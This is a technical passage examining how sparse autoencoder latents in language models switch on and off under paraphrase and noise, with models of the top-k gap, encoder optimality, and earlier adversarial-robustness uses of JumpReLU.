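Huang and colleagues trained their main SAEs on 10 million token vectors from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. To test sensitivity, they had GPT-4o paraphrase short texts and reviewed the results by hand. They compared SAEs on 148 pairs, each consisting of a text and its paraphrase.

The researchers average the activation vectors of all the tokens in a text, up to 64, and give the SAE that average instead of each token separately. Since a pre-activation is a linear function of x plus a constant, a latent's score on the average vector is its average score over the tokens. A latent that scores 5 on one word and −0.5 on 19 others averages −0.225, so it counts as inactive on the text. Latents that score well throughout a text are therefore more likely to count as active than those that respond strongly to one word.

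To separate the effects of width and k, they trained SAEs with 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 latents, each with k = 32, 64 and 128. They trained three SAEs for each of the nine combinations, from different random starts. Averaged over the three widths, the results were:

| k | Near-cutoff share | Sensitivity of rare latents |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 10% | 0.645 |
| 64 | 27% | 0.591 |
| 128 | 54% | 0.497 |

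The near-cutoff share is the fraction of inputs with a top-k gap below 0.01. This share and sensitivity both barely changed with SAE width. Sensitivity averaged 0.575, 0.589 and 0.570 from the narrowest SAEs to the widest. Reconstruction improved as k grew, so choosing k by reconstruction error alone would have selected the SAEs with the least reliable rare latents.

"Rare" latents here are those active on between 0.5% and 5% of a separate sample of activation vectors. In one of the widest SAEs, about 2,600 of the 11,900 latents that ever activated were in this range. Almost 8,800 were rarer still, and the researchers left them out because they had too little data on each. The results for rare latents therefore don't cover most of the dictionary.

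Latents between rare and common lose almost exactly as much sensitivity as rare ones. Between the SAEs with 3,072 latents and k = 32 and those with 12,288 latents and k = 128, the sensitivity of rare latents fell from 0.650 to 0.585, while that of the middle group fell from 0.683 to 0.617. Huang and colleagues stress that common latents, which are active on at least half of the vectors, stay reliable.

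### Why a larger k crowds the cutoff

A simple model explains why k matters and width doesn't. Suppose the scores on an input are independent and have an exponential upper tail of rate r, so the number of latents above a given score falls by a factor of e for each 1/r increase in that score.

Now take the (k+1)-th largest score as a reference point. Exactly k latents score above it. An exponential tail looks the same from any starting point, so the amount by which each of these latents exceeds the reference score is itself exponential, with a mean of 1/r. The top-k gap is the smallest of these k excesses. The smallest of k independent exponential quantities averages 1/k times the mean of one, so

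E[top-k gap] = 1/(r·k)

The mean gap doesn't depend on the number of latents in the SAE. Doubling the width raises the cutoff, because more latents compete for the same k places, but scores near the cutoff stay just as far apart. The formula is a case of a standard result on the gaps between ranked values, which *Spacings Around An Order Statistic* (Nagaraja, Bharath and Zhang, 2017) extends to other distributions. In general, if there are on average D scores per unit at the cutoff, the mean gap is about 1/D. With an exponential tail, D is r·k.

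The model also predicts the near-cutoff share. Since the gap is exponential,

share = 1 − e^(−0.01·r·k), or −ln(1 − share) = 0.01·r·k

so −ln(1 − share) should double whenever k doubles. Huang and colleagues give shares for four SAEs in which width and k grow together:

| Width and k | Near-cutoff share | −ln(1 − share) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768, k = 16 | 3.7% | 0.038 | – |
| 3,072, k = 32 | 10.3% | 0.109 | 2.9 times |
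| 6,144, k = 64 | 26.7% | 0.311 | 2.9 times |
| 12,288, k = 128 | 54.0% | 0.777 | 2.5 times |

The crowding grows faster than the model predicts, possibly because the SAEs have different score scales. If SAEs with a larger k tend to have smaller scores, more gaps fall below a fixed 0.01 for that reason alone. The comparison therefore only illustrates the model.

The tail may also be heavier than exponential, with more very high scores. In that case, a larger k lowers the cutoff to where scores are packed more tightly relative to the number above them. The k = 128 SAE shows signs of a heavier tail. Half of the latents in its top 128 exceed the cutoff by less than 0.875. In an exponential tail with that median, an eighth of them would exceed the cutoff by more than 2.6, but the top eighth exceeds it by at least 4.47.

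The model fits better near the cutoff. In the same data, about 16 latents per text score within 0.156 above the cutoff, or one for every 0.01 of score. With that spacing, the model predicts a near-cutoff share of about 64%, not far from the measured 54%. The mean gap also tests the model, because if gaps are exponentially distributed, the share below 0.01 determines their mean. In SAEs trained on 200,000 and 1 million tokens, the shares of 66.5% and 61.8% imply mean gaps of 0.009 and 0.010, and the measured means were 0.009 and 0.011. With 10 million tokens, the predicted mean is 0.013 and the measured mean is 0.024, but the measurement has a standard error of 0.009.

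The prediction about width holds in a larger model too. Huang and colleagues trained SAEs with k = 64 on Google's Gemma 2 9B. The near-cutoff share was 18.5% with 16,384 latents and 18.6% with 65,536.

### Latents near the cutoff drop out more often

The near-cutoff share describes an input as a whole. To see which latents a paraphrase switches off, Huang and colleagues sorted the selected latents in a k = 128 SAE into eight groups of equal size by margin, the distance to the best score outside the top k:

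| Margin on the original text | Share that dropped out | Average rank, original | Average rank, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.156 | 94.1% | 120 | 156 |
| 0.156 to 0.337 | 89.6% | 104 | 133 |
| 0.337 to 0.561 | 83.0% | 88 | 120 |
| 0.561 to 0.875 | 67.7% | 72 | 99 |
| 0.875 to 1.31 | 44.7% | 56 | 80 |
| 1.31 to 2.1 | 20.3% | 41 | 57 |
| 2.1 to 4.47 | 8.0% | 26 | 38 |
| Above 4.47 | 0.6% | 10 | 13 |

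The drop rate falls steadily with distance from the cutoff, as expected, but the figures near the top are probably too high. The table covers 37,756 latents, almost exactly 128 for each of the 295 pairs the researchers kept after review. It therefore seems to include every latent in the top 128, even those the ReLU had already set to zero, which can't drop out.

Latents with margins between 0.561 and 0.875 had an average rank of 99 on the paraphrase, well inside the top 128, yet 67.7% of them counted as dropped. This would also be expected if a latent counts as dropped whenever its activation on the paraphrase is zero, even if it is still in the top 128. Latents that were already at zero on the original text would then raise the drop rates near the cutoff.

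Huang and colleagues also measure how well the margin predicts which latents drop out. They use the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen latent that dropped out had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen one that stayed. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. At layer 8 it was 0.728. The eight groups above imply an AUROC of about 0.90, so the two results probably cover different sets of latents. The lower one may cover only rare latents, or only latents with positive scores. Either way, it is the safer guide to how well the margin predicts which really active latents drop out.

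At six other layers of GPT-2 small, the AUROC ranged from 0.747 to 0.850. The researchers describe a smooth decline with depth, from 0.850 at layer 4 to 0.747 at layer 11, but layer 8 has a lower value than the three layers after it. The layer 8 value also comes from one SAE, while the others are averages of two.

A similar test on a JumpReLU SAE avoids the problem with inactive latents. Huang and colleagues took an SAE with about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B from the *Gemma Scope* collection, and measured how far each active latent was above its own threshold. Across 148 pairs of texts and paraphrases, they found 9,174 cases of an active latent. Of those within 0.196 of the threshold, 62% were inactive on the paraphrase, compared with 1.5% of those furthest away. Score scales differ between SAEs, so these rates can't show whether TopK or JumpReLU is more stable. The test also gives the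 density of latents just above the thresholds, which the histograms of JumpReLU SAEs don't provide. About six latents per text were within 0.196 above their thresholds, or roughly 30 per unit of score.

The margin should predict drops, because smaller margins must lead to more drops if paraphrases change all margins by similar amounts. A high AUROC confirms that the changes are similar enough for the margin to predict drops within one SAE. It doesn't show that crowding is why sensitivity falls as k grows.

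### Two figures that don't fit

Some of the numbers that Huang and colleagues report affect how far their results can be trusted. For the SAE with k = 128, they report that an average of 131 rare latents are active on each text, which is impossible because at most 128 latents of any kind can be active. They also report 918 cases of an active rare latent over 148 pairs, or about six per pair. Most likely, 131 is the number of different rare latents that were active on at least one text.

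If so, the sensitivity of rare latents on these pairs depends on a small sample of about 131 latents, each active around seven times. The result changes a good deal with the texts. On another set of 1,712 pairs, the same SAEs had a sensitivity of 0.467 instead of 0.585.

The other, more serious discrepancy is in the sensitivity of rare latents in the SAEs with 12,288 latents and k = 128, which is 0.585 in most of the paper but 0.454 in a table on the effects of widening the top-k gap. The near-cutoff share, reconstruction error and number of seeds are identical, so these are evidently the same SAEs, and according to the caption they were evaluated in the same way. The lower figure is close to the 0.467 from the separate collection, so it may come from different texts, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

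The two figures for sensitivity at width 12,288 and k = 128, 0.585 and 0.454, differ by 13 percentage points, almost as much as the whole effect of k in the grid (14.8 points). The grid's averages suggest that 0.454 belongs there, although the rest of the paper uses 0.585. Sensitivity at this width averages 0.570 over the three values of k. If it was 0.454 at k = 128, it averaged 0.63 at k = 32 and 64, which fits the claimed decline. If it was 0.585, the other two averaged about 0.56, and a larger k did not reduce sensitivity at this width.

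### Does crowding explain the lost latents?

Even if sensitivity does fall as k grows, crowding at the cutoff may not be the cause. If it were, SAEs with a higher near-cutoff share should generally have lower sensitivity. Huang and colleagues' own results often don't follow this pattern:

| Language model and SAE | k | Near-cutoff share | Sensitivity of rare latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 200,000 training tokens | 32 | 9.6% | 0.802 |
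| GPT-2 small, 200,000 training tokens | 128 | 66.5% | 0.793 |
| GPT-2 small, 10 million training tokens | 32 | 10.3% | 0.650 |
| GPT-2 small, 10 million training tokens | 128 | 54.0% | 0.585 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32 | 17.8% | 0.987 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 128 | 74.4% | 0.929 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,384 latents | 64 | 18.5% | 0.672 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 65,536 latents | 64 | 18.6% | 0.647 |

(For GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model from Alibaba, the SAEs with k = 128 are also four times as wide as those with k = 32.)

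The Qwen SAE with k = 128 has the most crowded cutoff in the table and one of the highest sensitivities. But comparisons between language models are weak evidence because their score scales differ. The GPT-2 results are stronger evidence. After 200,000 tokens of training, the SAEs with k = 128 have seven times the near-cutoff share of those with k = 32, but almost the same sensitivity. More training makes the cutoff less crowded but the latents less reliable.

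Across GPT-2 layers, too, a higher near-cutoff share doesn't always come with lower sensitivity. In SAEs trained on 1 million tokens, layer 2 has the highest near-cutoff share (69.2%) and the lowest sensitivity (0.606), as the crowding account predicts. But layer 10 has a lower near-cutoff share than layer 8 (43.8% against 55.4%) and is also less sensitive (0.721 against 0.793). Huang and colleagues' training repair, covered in a later section, raises sensitivity on GPT-2 without changing the near-cutoff share.

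The gap model may explain why the share is a poor guide. A larger k puts more latents close to the cutoff, but it also makes more latents active. Under an exponential tail, the mean margin of an active latent is 1/r for any k. The fraction of active latents within a given distance of the cutoff is therefore the same at k = 32 and k = 128, even though the top-k gap is four times smaller at k = 128. If paraphrases change the margins by similar amounts in both cases, the drop rate should be about the same.

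Crowding would reduce sensitivity if the tail also became steeper, putting active latents closer to the cutoff on average. The near-cutoff shares weakly suggest this, since they imply that r rises from 0.34 at k = 32 to 0.61 at k = 128, which would lower the average margin from 2.9 to 1.6. But a change in score scale would produce the same figures, and it would shrink both the margins and the effect of a paraphrase.

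The 0.01 limit is also tiny compared with the changes paraphrases cause. Even among latents with margins between 0.875 and 1.31, 45% dropped out, so paraphrases must often change a latent's margin by about 1. Whether the top-k gap is 0.005 or 0.05 hardly matters for changes that large. The gap matters more for much smaller disturbances, such as the noise in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, whose first effect is to change which latents enter the top k. The next section compares the gap with the size of the change.

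Huang and colleagues treat the near-cutoff share as a property of the trained SAE and report the same value for both collections of paraphrase pairs. They probably measured it on ordinary token vectors, but they measured sensitivity on averages over whole texts. This is a problem because an SAE's near-cutoff share could be high on one kind of vector and low on the other.

Another possible reason sensitivity falls as k grows is that the latents being compared differ. The average latent is active on at most k/M of inputs, where M is the number of latents. This is 4.2% in an SAE with 3,072 latents and k = 128, near the top of the "rare" range of 0.5% to 5%. With 12,288 latents and k = 32, it is 0.26%, below the range. Latents in the rare group are therefore fairly typical of the first SAE but unusually frequent for the second.

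A different k can also change what the latents represent. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments on artificial data, the SAE learned the true features when its L0 matched the number of features actually present. When L0 was too high, some latents mixed several features, though many were still correct. When it was too low, every latent was affected. If a latent responds to a mixture of features, a paraphrase that changes one of them might turn the latent off, even if the gap at the cutoff was wide. This is only a possible explanation, because the experiments don't test paraphrases.

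Tian and colleagues' results also make it unlikely that more active latents always mean lower sensitivity. In 29 JumpReLU SAEs from *Gemma Scope*, sensitivity rose slightly with L0 at a fixed width. It fell with width, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Both trends remained after the researchers adjusted for how often latents activate. Neither trend matches what one would expect from the GPT-2 grid, where a higher k lowers sensitivity and width makes little difference.

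The activation function alone doesn't explain the contrast. Tian and colleagues also tested seven kinds of SAE, including TopK, with 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. Sensitivity generally rose with L0 in these SAEs too, although the results were noisy. However, they looked for activations on the tokens of newly written texts, not on an average vector, and their filters removed latents that depended on a longer context. Their SAEs were also far wider, and a typical latent in them is active much less often than the latents Huang and colleagues call rare.

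Changing only k when running a single trained TopK SAE would isolate the effect of the cutoff's position, because the latents, their meanings and the score scale would stay the same. If the same latents dropped out more often at a larger k, the cutoff's position would have to be the cause.

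## When a latent flips, is the boundary or the size of the change responsible?

An active latent switches off when a disturbance reduces its margin by more than the whole of it. Write m for the latent's margin on the original input and η for the change in that margin, so that a negative η brings the latent closer to switching off. The latent switches off when

η < −m

Under ReLU and JumpReLU, η is the change in the latent's own score. Under TopK, it is that change minus the change in the rank cutoff. Huang and colleagues state the test in this form. It follows that the chance that an active latent switches off is the chance that η falls below −m.

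A flip rate alone therefore reveals little about why latents flip. Suppose that 30% of active latents switch off in each of two SAEs with the same scale of scores. Margins and changes are both around 0.01 in the first SAE and around 1 in the second. The first SAE's latents are barely on, and widening every margin by 0.05 would prevent nearly all the flips. The same widening would prevent almost none in the second SAE, where the disturbance greatly changed the encoder's scores. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing both the margins and the changes.

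### Most paraphrase drops are not near-ties

Huang and colleagues collected 49 cases in which a rare latent was in the top 128 on a text and outside it on a paraphrase. On the original text, the median margin above the cutoff was 0.285, which is 28 times the 0.01 they use to define a near-cutoff input. On the paraphrase, the median rank was 158, or 30 places below the cutoff. Near the cutoff, this SAE has about one latent per 0.01 of score, so 30 places correspond to roughly 0.3. A typical latent therefore seems to have moved by about 0.6 relative to the cutoff, much further than a near-tie would require.

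The five printed examples give a different impression, because all five latents ranked 128th on the original text, with margins between 0.017 and 0.035. Even among these, the size of the change varies widely. A latent with a margin of 0.018 fell to rank 134 when GPT-4o reworded a sentence about ad blockers, which is a near-tie. Another, with a margin of 0.030 on a disclaimer about columnists' opinions, fell to rank 223 and would have left the top 128 even with a margin many times larger.

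Huang and colleagues selected the 49 cases by whether the latent was in the top 128, so some of these latents were never active. For those, we should measure the distance to zero, which kept them inactive, rather than the distance to the rank cutoff.

The JumpReLU SAE from *Gemma Scope* that Huang and colleagues tested avoids this problem, because every latent they counted was above its threshold. They also report the average margin before and after the paraphrase, which makes it possible to compare the margins with the changes directly:

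| Margin on the original text | Average margin, original | Average margin, paraphrase | Average change | Share of all drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.196 | 0.10 | −0.34 | −0.43 | 26% |
| 0.196 to 0.546 | 0.37 | −0.02 | −0.38 | 30% |
| 0.546 to 1.411 | 0.94 | 0.54 | −0.39 | 30% |
| 1.411 to 3.131 | 2.13 | 1.68 | −0.45 | 12% |
| 3.131 to 7.584 | 4.70 | 3.95 | −0.74 | 2% |
| Above 7.584 | 16.46 | 15.50 | −0.97 | 1% |

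(The last column combines the number of latents in each group with the group's drop rate.)

Scores fall on average in every group. Some of this fall is a selection effect, because the test starts with latents that happened to be active on the original text, and these tend to score lower on a second text.

Individual margins change much more than the average does. In the third group, the average margin falls from 0.94 to 0.54, yet 29% of the latents end up below their thresholds. If the changes are roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation must be about 1, which is ten times the average margin in the group nearest the threshold.

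About 44% of the drops come from latents that were more than 0.546 above their thresholds. If every latent in the group nearest the threshold moved out to the next group, and then dropped out at that group's rate of 48% instead of 62%, the total number of drops would fall by only about 6%.

For paraphrases, the size of the change explains more of the flips than closeness to the boundary does. The boundary still matters, because a latent with a margin of 5 usually stays on and one with a margin of 0.1 usually doesn't. But a change this large may reflect a real difference in how the language model represents the two texts, and an SAE whose latents didn't respond to that difference would describe the model less faithfully.

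### Adding noise to the scores

A better way to study small disturbances would be to control their size. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* comes close to this by adding random noise to the scores. For each latent, the encoder produces an average score and a noise level, draws a score from the corresponding normal distribution, and only then applies the selection rule. The researchers hoped the noise would push the SAE towards more general features. The SAEs have 2,048 latents and k = 256, and take their input from a 512-dimensional layer in a one-layer language model.

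In an ordinary TopK SAE trained without noise, the median top-k gap was 0.0001, and 99% of gaps were below 0.0006. The smallest noise that the noisy SAEs allowed had a standard deviation of 0.05, 80 to 540 times these values.

These figures closely fit the exponential model of the gap. Under that model, the 99th percentile should be 6.6 times the median, and here it is 6.75 times (540 to 80). The model also gives a mean gap of about 0.00013, so there are about 7,500 latents per unit of score at the cutoff.

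A tiny gap by itself doesn't mean that noise replaces many latents. If noise changes each latent's score by Δ, independently of the others, the expected number that leave the top k is about

D · E|Δ| / 2

where D is the number of latents per unit of score at the cutoff. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001, as large as the median gap, would replace about 0.3 of the 256 latents on an average input. The gap tells us when the first swap becomes likely, and the density tells us how many swaps follow.

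If the tail is exponential, the average margin of an active latent is k times the mean gap, or about 0.034 here. This figure is rough, because the top 256 latents are an eighth of the total and the exponential shape may not hold that far down. Even the smallest noise in the study, 0.05, is larger than this average margin, so it should replace a large part of the active set.

That is what the researchers found. They ran each token through a noisy SAE twice, with fresh noise each time, and computed the Jaccard overlap between the two sets of selected latents:

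| Noise | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | L0 under JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 270 |
| 0.082 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 269 |
| 0.135 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 268 |
| 0.223 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 331 |
| 0.368 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 203 |
| 0.607 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 122 |

Two random selections of 256 latents out of 2,048 would have an overlap of 0.067. For two sets of equal size, an overlap of 0.29 means that 45% of the latents in one set are also in the other, and an overlap of 0.71 means that 83% are.

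In one TopK SAE, at a noise level of about 0.22, only 29% of the latents selected on a noisy pass were in the top 256 by average score. Another 47% ranked lower, and the remaining 24% had an average score of zero, so they were selected only because of noise. The noise also displaced latents near the top of the ranking, so the problem was not confined to near-ties at the cutoff.

### Why JumpReLU fares differently

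A TopK SAE always selects 256 latents. When noise raises the scores of enough inactive latents, some of them replace latents that have real evidence for being on. A JumpReLU latent with an average score of zero switches on only if its noise exceeds its threshold, and another latent switching off does not cause it to switch on.

Comparing latents with one another on each input can't fully explain the difference between TopK and JumpReLU, because BatchTopK has the lowest overlap at most noise levels. The noise study selects the largest scores across batches of 1,024 tokens, which are large enough that the cutoff behaves almost like a threshold shared by all latents. If the per-input comparison were the only cause, BatchTopK should have been closer to JumpReLU than TopK was. Training may matter more, since JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent and its encoder may have learned to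 keep scores further from these thresholds.

The JumpReLU overlap supports that idea. It stays between 0.71 and 0.72 as the noise rises from 0.05 to about 0.17. If the margins were fixed, more than three times as much noise should cause many more flips. The margins probably grew with the noise during training, although the study doesn't report them.

JumpReLU has trouble keeping the number of active latents (L0) on target because it doesn't fix that number as TopK does. Training must find thresholds that give the right L0 despite the noise. Up to a noise level of 0.135, L0 stayed near 270, slightly above the target of 256 and almost the same as without noise. At higher noise levels, it first rose to 331 and then fell to 122.

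The fall has to come from training. If the thresholds of a finished SAE stayed where they were, noise would normally raise L0, because many more latents lie just below their thresholds than just above them. With an exponential tail in which active latents exceed their thresholds by m on average, noise of size σ multiplies L0 by

e^(σ²/2m²)

For m = 0.1 and σ = 0.05, that is an increase of 13%. An L0 of 122 therefore means training ended with scores and thresholds that leave too few latents active. The researchers' explanation is that the L0 penalty couldn't lower the thresholds fast enough.

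The two failures also affect reconstruction differently. For TopK and BatchTopK, reconstruction and overlap get worse together as the noise rises, with correlations of about 0.95. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* takes this as evidence that the changing selection damages the reconstruction. But the noise affects both, so a correlation across noise levels can't show that one causes the other. Noise also corrupts the activations of latents that stay selected.

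Among the JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 between 240 and 320, the overlap stayed nearly constant as the noise increased, but the share of variance that the reconstruction explained fell from 78% to 68%. Something other than changes in which latents were active must have caused that loss, and it probably accounts for some of the loss under TopK too.

### How far the noise results carry over

The researchers measured the gap in an SAE trained without noise, but the overlaps come from SAEs that had noise throughout training and could adapt to it. The ratio of 80 to 540 therefore compares the noise in one SAE with the gap in another. A direct test would add noise to an ordinary SAE after training, but no one did that here.

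The noise also differs from any disturbance of the input because it moves each latent's score independently, so it can freely swap the order of two latents with nearly the same encoder direction. A change in the activation vector changes all 2,048 scores through the same 512 numbers, so the scores of those two latents move together.

It is also very strong for an input disturbance. If the inputs and encoder directions all have length 1, which the study doesn't guarantee, a random disturbance in 512 dimensions would have to be about 1.1 times as long as the input to change scores by 0.05. A disturbance 0.2% as long as the input would change scores by about 0.0001. That is about the same as the median gap, but by the formula above it would replace less than one latent in 256.

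All the SAEs take their input from the same layer of one very small model, and they share one dictionary size and one sparsity target. Because k is an eighth of the dictionary, the cutoff is much deeper in the ranking than in most SAEs, whose cutoffs probably fall where scores are less crowded. The low overlaps occurred with noise larger than typical margins, so they don't measure how often ordinary inputs cause flips.

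### Would a better encoder remove the jumps?

The jumps may come from the encoder's single pass. If so, a solver that searched for the best activations on each input, given the decoder directions, would remove them.

It is easiest to check when the decoder directions are orthonormal, meaning that they all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. No SAE with more latents than dimensions can satisfy this, but the exact solutions are then simple. Write y for x − b_dec and u_i for d_i · y, the amount of y that lies along latent i's decoder direction. The squared error is

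‖y − Σ a_i d_i‖² = constant + Σ (u_i − a_i)²

where the constant doesn't depend on the activations. Each latent contributes its own term, so one can find the best activations latent by latent:

| Sparsity rule | Best activation | Equivalent SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty λ for each active latent (L0) | u_i if u_i is above √λ, otherwise 0 | JumpReLU with threshold √λ |
| Penalty of c times each activation (L1) | u_i − c/2 if that is positive, otherwise 0 | ReLU with bias −c/2 |
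| At most k active latents | u_i for the k largest positive u_i, otherwise 0 | TopK |

The first two rows extend the earlier single-latent results to a whole dictionary. They are usually called hard thresholding, which jumps to zero, and soft thresholding, which falls smoothly to zero. If at most k latents can be active, keeping latent i reduces the error by u_i², so keeping the k largest minimizes the error.

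In this case, the ordinary one-pass encoders are already perfect if their encoder directions equal the decoder directions. JumpReLU and TopK still jump because of the sparsity rule, so a better encoder can't remove the jump while the rule stays the same.

At the boundary, two different active sets are equally good but have different activations, as with a trained JumpReLU threshold at its balance point. A solver that always finds the best answer must therefore switch abruptly between them.

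### What a better encoder does change

When decoder directions overlap, a one-pass encoder can put the boundary in the wrong place. Take three latents, A, B and C, with decoder directions of length 1. A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and C is at right angles to both. The input is

y = d_A + 0.4 d_B + g d_C

and g, the strength of C's feature, slowly rises from zero. The SAE may keep k = 2 latents. Its encoder directions equal its decoder directions and it has no biases, so the scores are 1.2 for A, 0.9 for B and g for C.

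| | One-pass TopK | Exact optimum |
|---|---|---|
| C replaces B when g reaches | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Jump in the reconstruction | 1.27 | 0.49 |
| Squared error just before the swap | 1.20 | 0.12 |
| Squared error just after the swap | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Overlap with A inflates B's score, so TopK keeps B long after C has become the better choice. The exact solver switches from B to C much earlier and recalculates A's activation when it does. Its reconstruction jumps less than half as far as TopK's in this example, and its error is the same on both sides of the switch. A better encoder can therefore move a boundary, shrink a jump and remove the sudden change in error, but the reconstruction here still jumps by 0.49.

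Finding the exact solution is rarely practical with an L0 penalty or a limit of k active latents. Chaudhry and colleagues point out that the problem is combinatorial and NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. An L1 penalty makes the problem much easier, and when the L1 solution is unique, it changes continuously with the input.

Exact activations can change continuously and still change much faster than the input. Suppose two active latents have decoder directions with a cosine similarity of 0.99. A small disturbance along the difference between those directions raises one exact activation and lowers the other, each by about seven times the length of the disturbance, so the activation vector moves ten times as far as the input. A one-pass encoder with encoder directions of length 1 is less accurate than the exact solver but more stable in this respect, because the disturbance can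 change each of these activations by at most its own length.

The reconstruction doesn't have this problem, because under an exact L1 solution it never moves further than the input does. Only the split of activation between the two latents is unstable. Chaudhry and colleagues propose adding a penalty on the squared activations. This limits how fast the exact activations can change, but latents can still switch on and off.

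### How far real encoders are from the optimum

Researchers call the difference between an encoder's output and the best available one the amortisation gap. The name comes from statistics, where "amortised" inference means learning one function for all inputs instead of solving each case separately. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines an SAE as a fast learned substitute for solving a sparse coding problem on every activation vector.

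*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that the amortisation gap can't be zero for an encoder with one linear step followed by a nonlinearity. The result holds when there are more possible features than input dimensions, two or more features can be active at once, and there are enough dimensions for an ideal method to recover them. The pre-activations are linear functions of the input, so they can vary in only as many independent ways as the input has dimensions. This is too little variation for the nonlinearity to recover every allowed combination of features.

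Their experiments suggest that the gap matters in practice. They gave several methods the true feature directions for artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, where three features were present at a time. An encoder with a hidden layer recovered the features' strengths better than the standard encoder, with a correlation almost 10% higher. Optimising the activations separately for each input did best.

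On GPT-2 small, the encoder with a hidden layer had a lower reconstruction error than the standard ReLU encoder (0.055 against 0.061) with fewer active latents (31 against 36). Its latents also scored higher for interpretability in an automated test. These results don't show whether its latents flip less often. O'Neill and colleagues left TopK and JumpReLU to future work.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies SAEs whose decoder directions have only a few nonzero entries, provides a little evidence on the choice of latents. It compares a trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method that selects latents and then calculates the best activations for them. In one setting, the two methods' selections overlapped by about 82%. This shows that two reasonable selection methods can put the boundary in different places for the same dictionary. The other 18% isn't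 a count of the encoder's mistakes, because the matching pursuit was not an exact solver and, in this setting, selected latents in a single step.

Better inference may not help much if the decoder directions are wrong. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested how well SAEs recover known features when the features occur in new combinations. They replaced the SAE's encoder with FISTA, an iterative solver for the L1 problem, and kept the SAE's decoder. The solver still recovered the features badly, but it was nearly perfect when given the true directions. They conclude that the main fault lies in the directions SAEs learn, so an exact encoder built on those directions would still base its boundaries on a faulty dictionary.

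### The encoder gap

Sulam and colleagues proved how large a disturbance has to be before it can seriously change the activations of an exact L1 solution. Their result depends on the encoder gap, which is a kind of margin and, unlike the similarly named amortisation gap, is unrelated to an encoder's errors.

Their encoder minimises

½‖x − Σ a_i d_i‖² + λ Σ |a_i|

and so allows negative activations. Let r be the part of x that the solution leaves unexplained. For every active latent, the size of d_i · r is exactly λ. For an inactive latent it is at most λ, and the latent can become active only when it reaches λ. The difference

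λ − |d_i · r|

is therefore zero for active latents and measures how far an inactive latent is from switching on. The encoder gap τ_s is the (s + 1)-th smallest of these differences. If 15 latents are active and s = 20, the gap skips the 15 active latents and the five inactive ones closest to switching on, and gives the distance for the next one.

Sulam and colleagues showed that if τ_s is greater than 2ν, then no disturbance of length ν or less can move the list of activations by more than

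ν / √(1 − η_s)

Here η_s measures how far any s decoder directions are from right angles to each other. It is zero if they are all at right angles and close to 1 if some nearly coincide. If two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.99, η_s is at least 0.99 and the bound is at least ten times the disturbance, which is consistent with the example above.

Under this guarantee, any of the five skipped latents might still switch on, and any of the 15 active ones might switch off. The bound holds anyway because an activation under an L1 penalty passes through zero smoothly. The encoder gap is therefore less strict than the top-k gap, which can't leave out a latent close to the cutoff because a single swap there changes the activations by a fixed amount. For the noise-free SAE with a median top-k gap of 0.0001, the equivalent guarantee for TopK would cover only disturbances shorter than 0.00005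 on a typical input, if the encoder directions have length 1.

No latent can be further than λ from switching on, so the guarantee never covers disturbances longer than λ/2. For inputs of length 1 or less, this limit is 0.1 when λ is 0.2 and 0.15 when λ is 0.3. Raising λ allows larger gaps, but it also switches off weak latents and shrinks the rest, so the activations describe the input less fully.

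The theorem doesn't apply directly to a trained SAE, because its encoder doesn't solve the L1 problem exactly. Large dictionaries also tend to contain near-duplicate latents, which push η_s towards 1 and make the bound too loose to be useful.

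## Do these discontinuities help or hurt against adversarial inputs?

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered slightly to make a neural network give a wrong output. Before JumpReLU and TopK became common in SAEs, researchers proposed each function as a way to protect image classifiers from such inputs. The TopK proposal relied on the function's jumps for this protection.

### JumpReLU as a retrofit

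Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019), in *JumpReLU*, replaced each ReLU in already trained classifiers with a JumpReLU, without retraining. All units shared one threshold, whereas each latent in a JumpReLU SAE learns its own. They expected that setting small positive signals to zero would dampen the effect of an adversarial change as it passed through the network. A higher threshold blocks more of these signals but makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary images.

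A threshold can block an adversarial change or magnify it. If the change raises a unit's score from zero to just below the threshold, the unit still outputs zero, whereas a ReLU unit would output the whole increase. But if the change pushes the score from just below the threshold to just above it, the output jumps from zero to the full score, which is a larger change than the one in the score.

Erichson and colleagues tested the classifiers against attackers with full access to the network. Under a standard gradient-based attack, accuracy was:

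| Classifier | With ReLU | With JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 66.69% | 83.21% |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 photographs | 6.38% | 18.56% |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 0.37% | 0.95% |
| Wide residual network with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 60.43% | 67.89% |

The retrofit lowered these classifiers' accuracy on unaltered images by less than two percentage points. It helped most of them but did almost nothing for the large network without adversarial training, meaning its training data included no adversarial inputs.

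By another of their measures, the apparent protection depends heavily on the attack. For that large network, an attack called DeepFool needed to change images by 1.4% on average before the retrofit and 14.3% after it. A stronger attack needed 1.3% before and 1.9% after. The stronger attack is the better guide, because a weak one may miss small changes that would fool the classifier.

Many adversarial images also still worked after the retrofit. Erichson and colleagues took images designed to fool the original ReLU version of the large network and gave them to the JumpReLU version, which classified only 0.39% correctly. In the same test, the JumpReLU version of the small CIFAR-10 network classified 45.75% correctly.

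### k-winners-take-all

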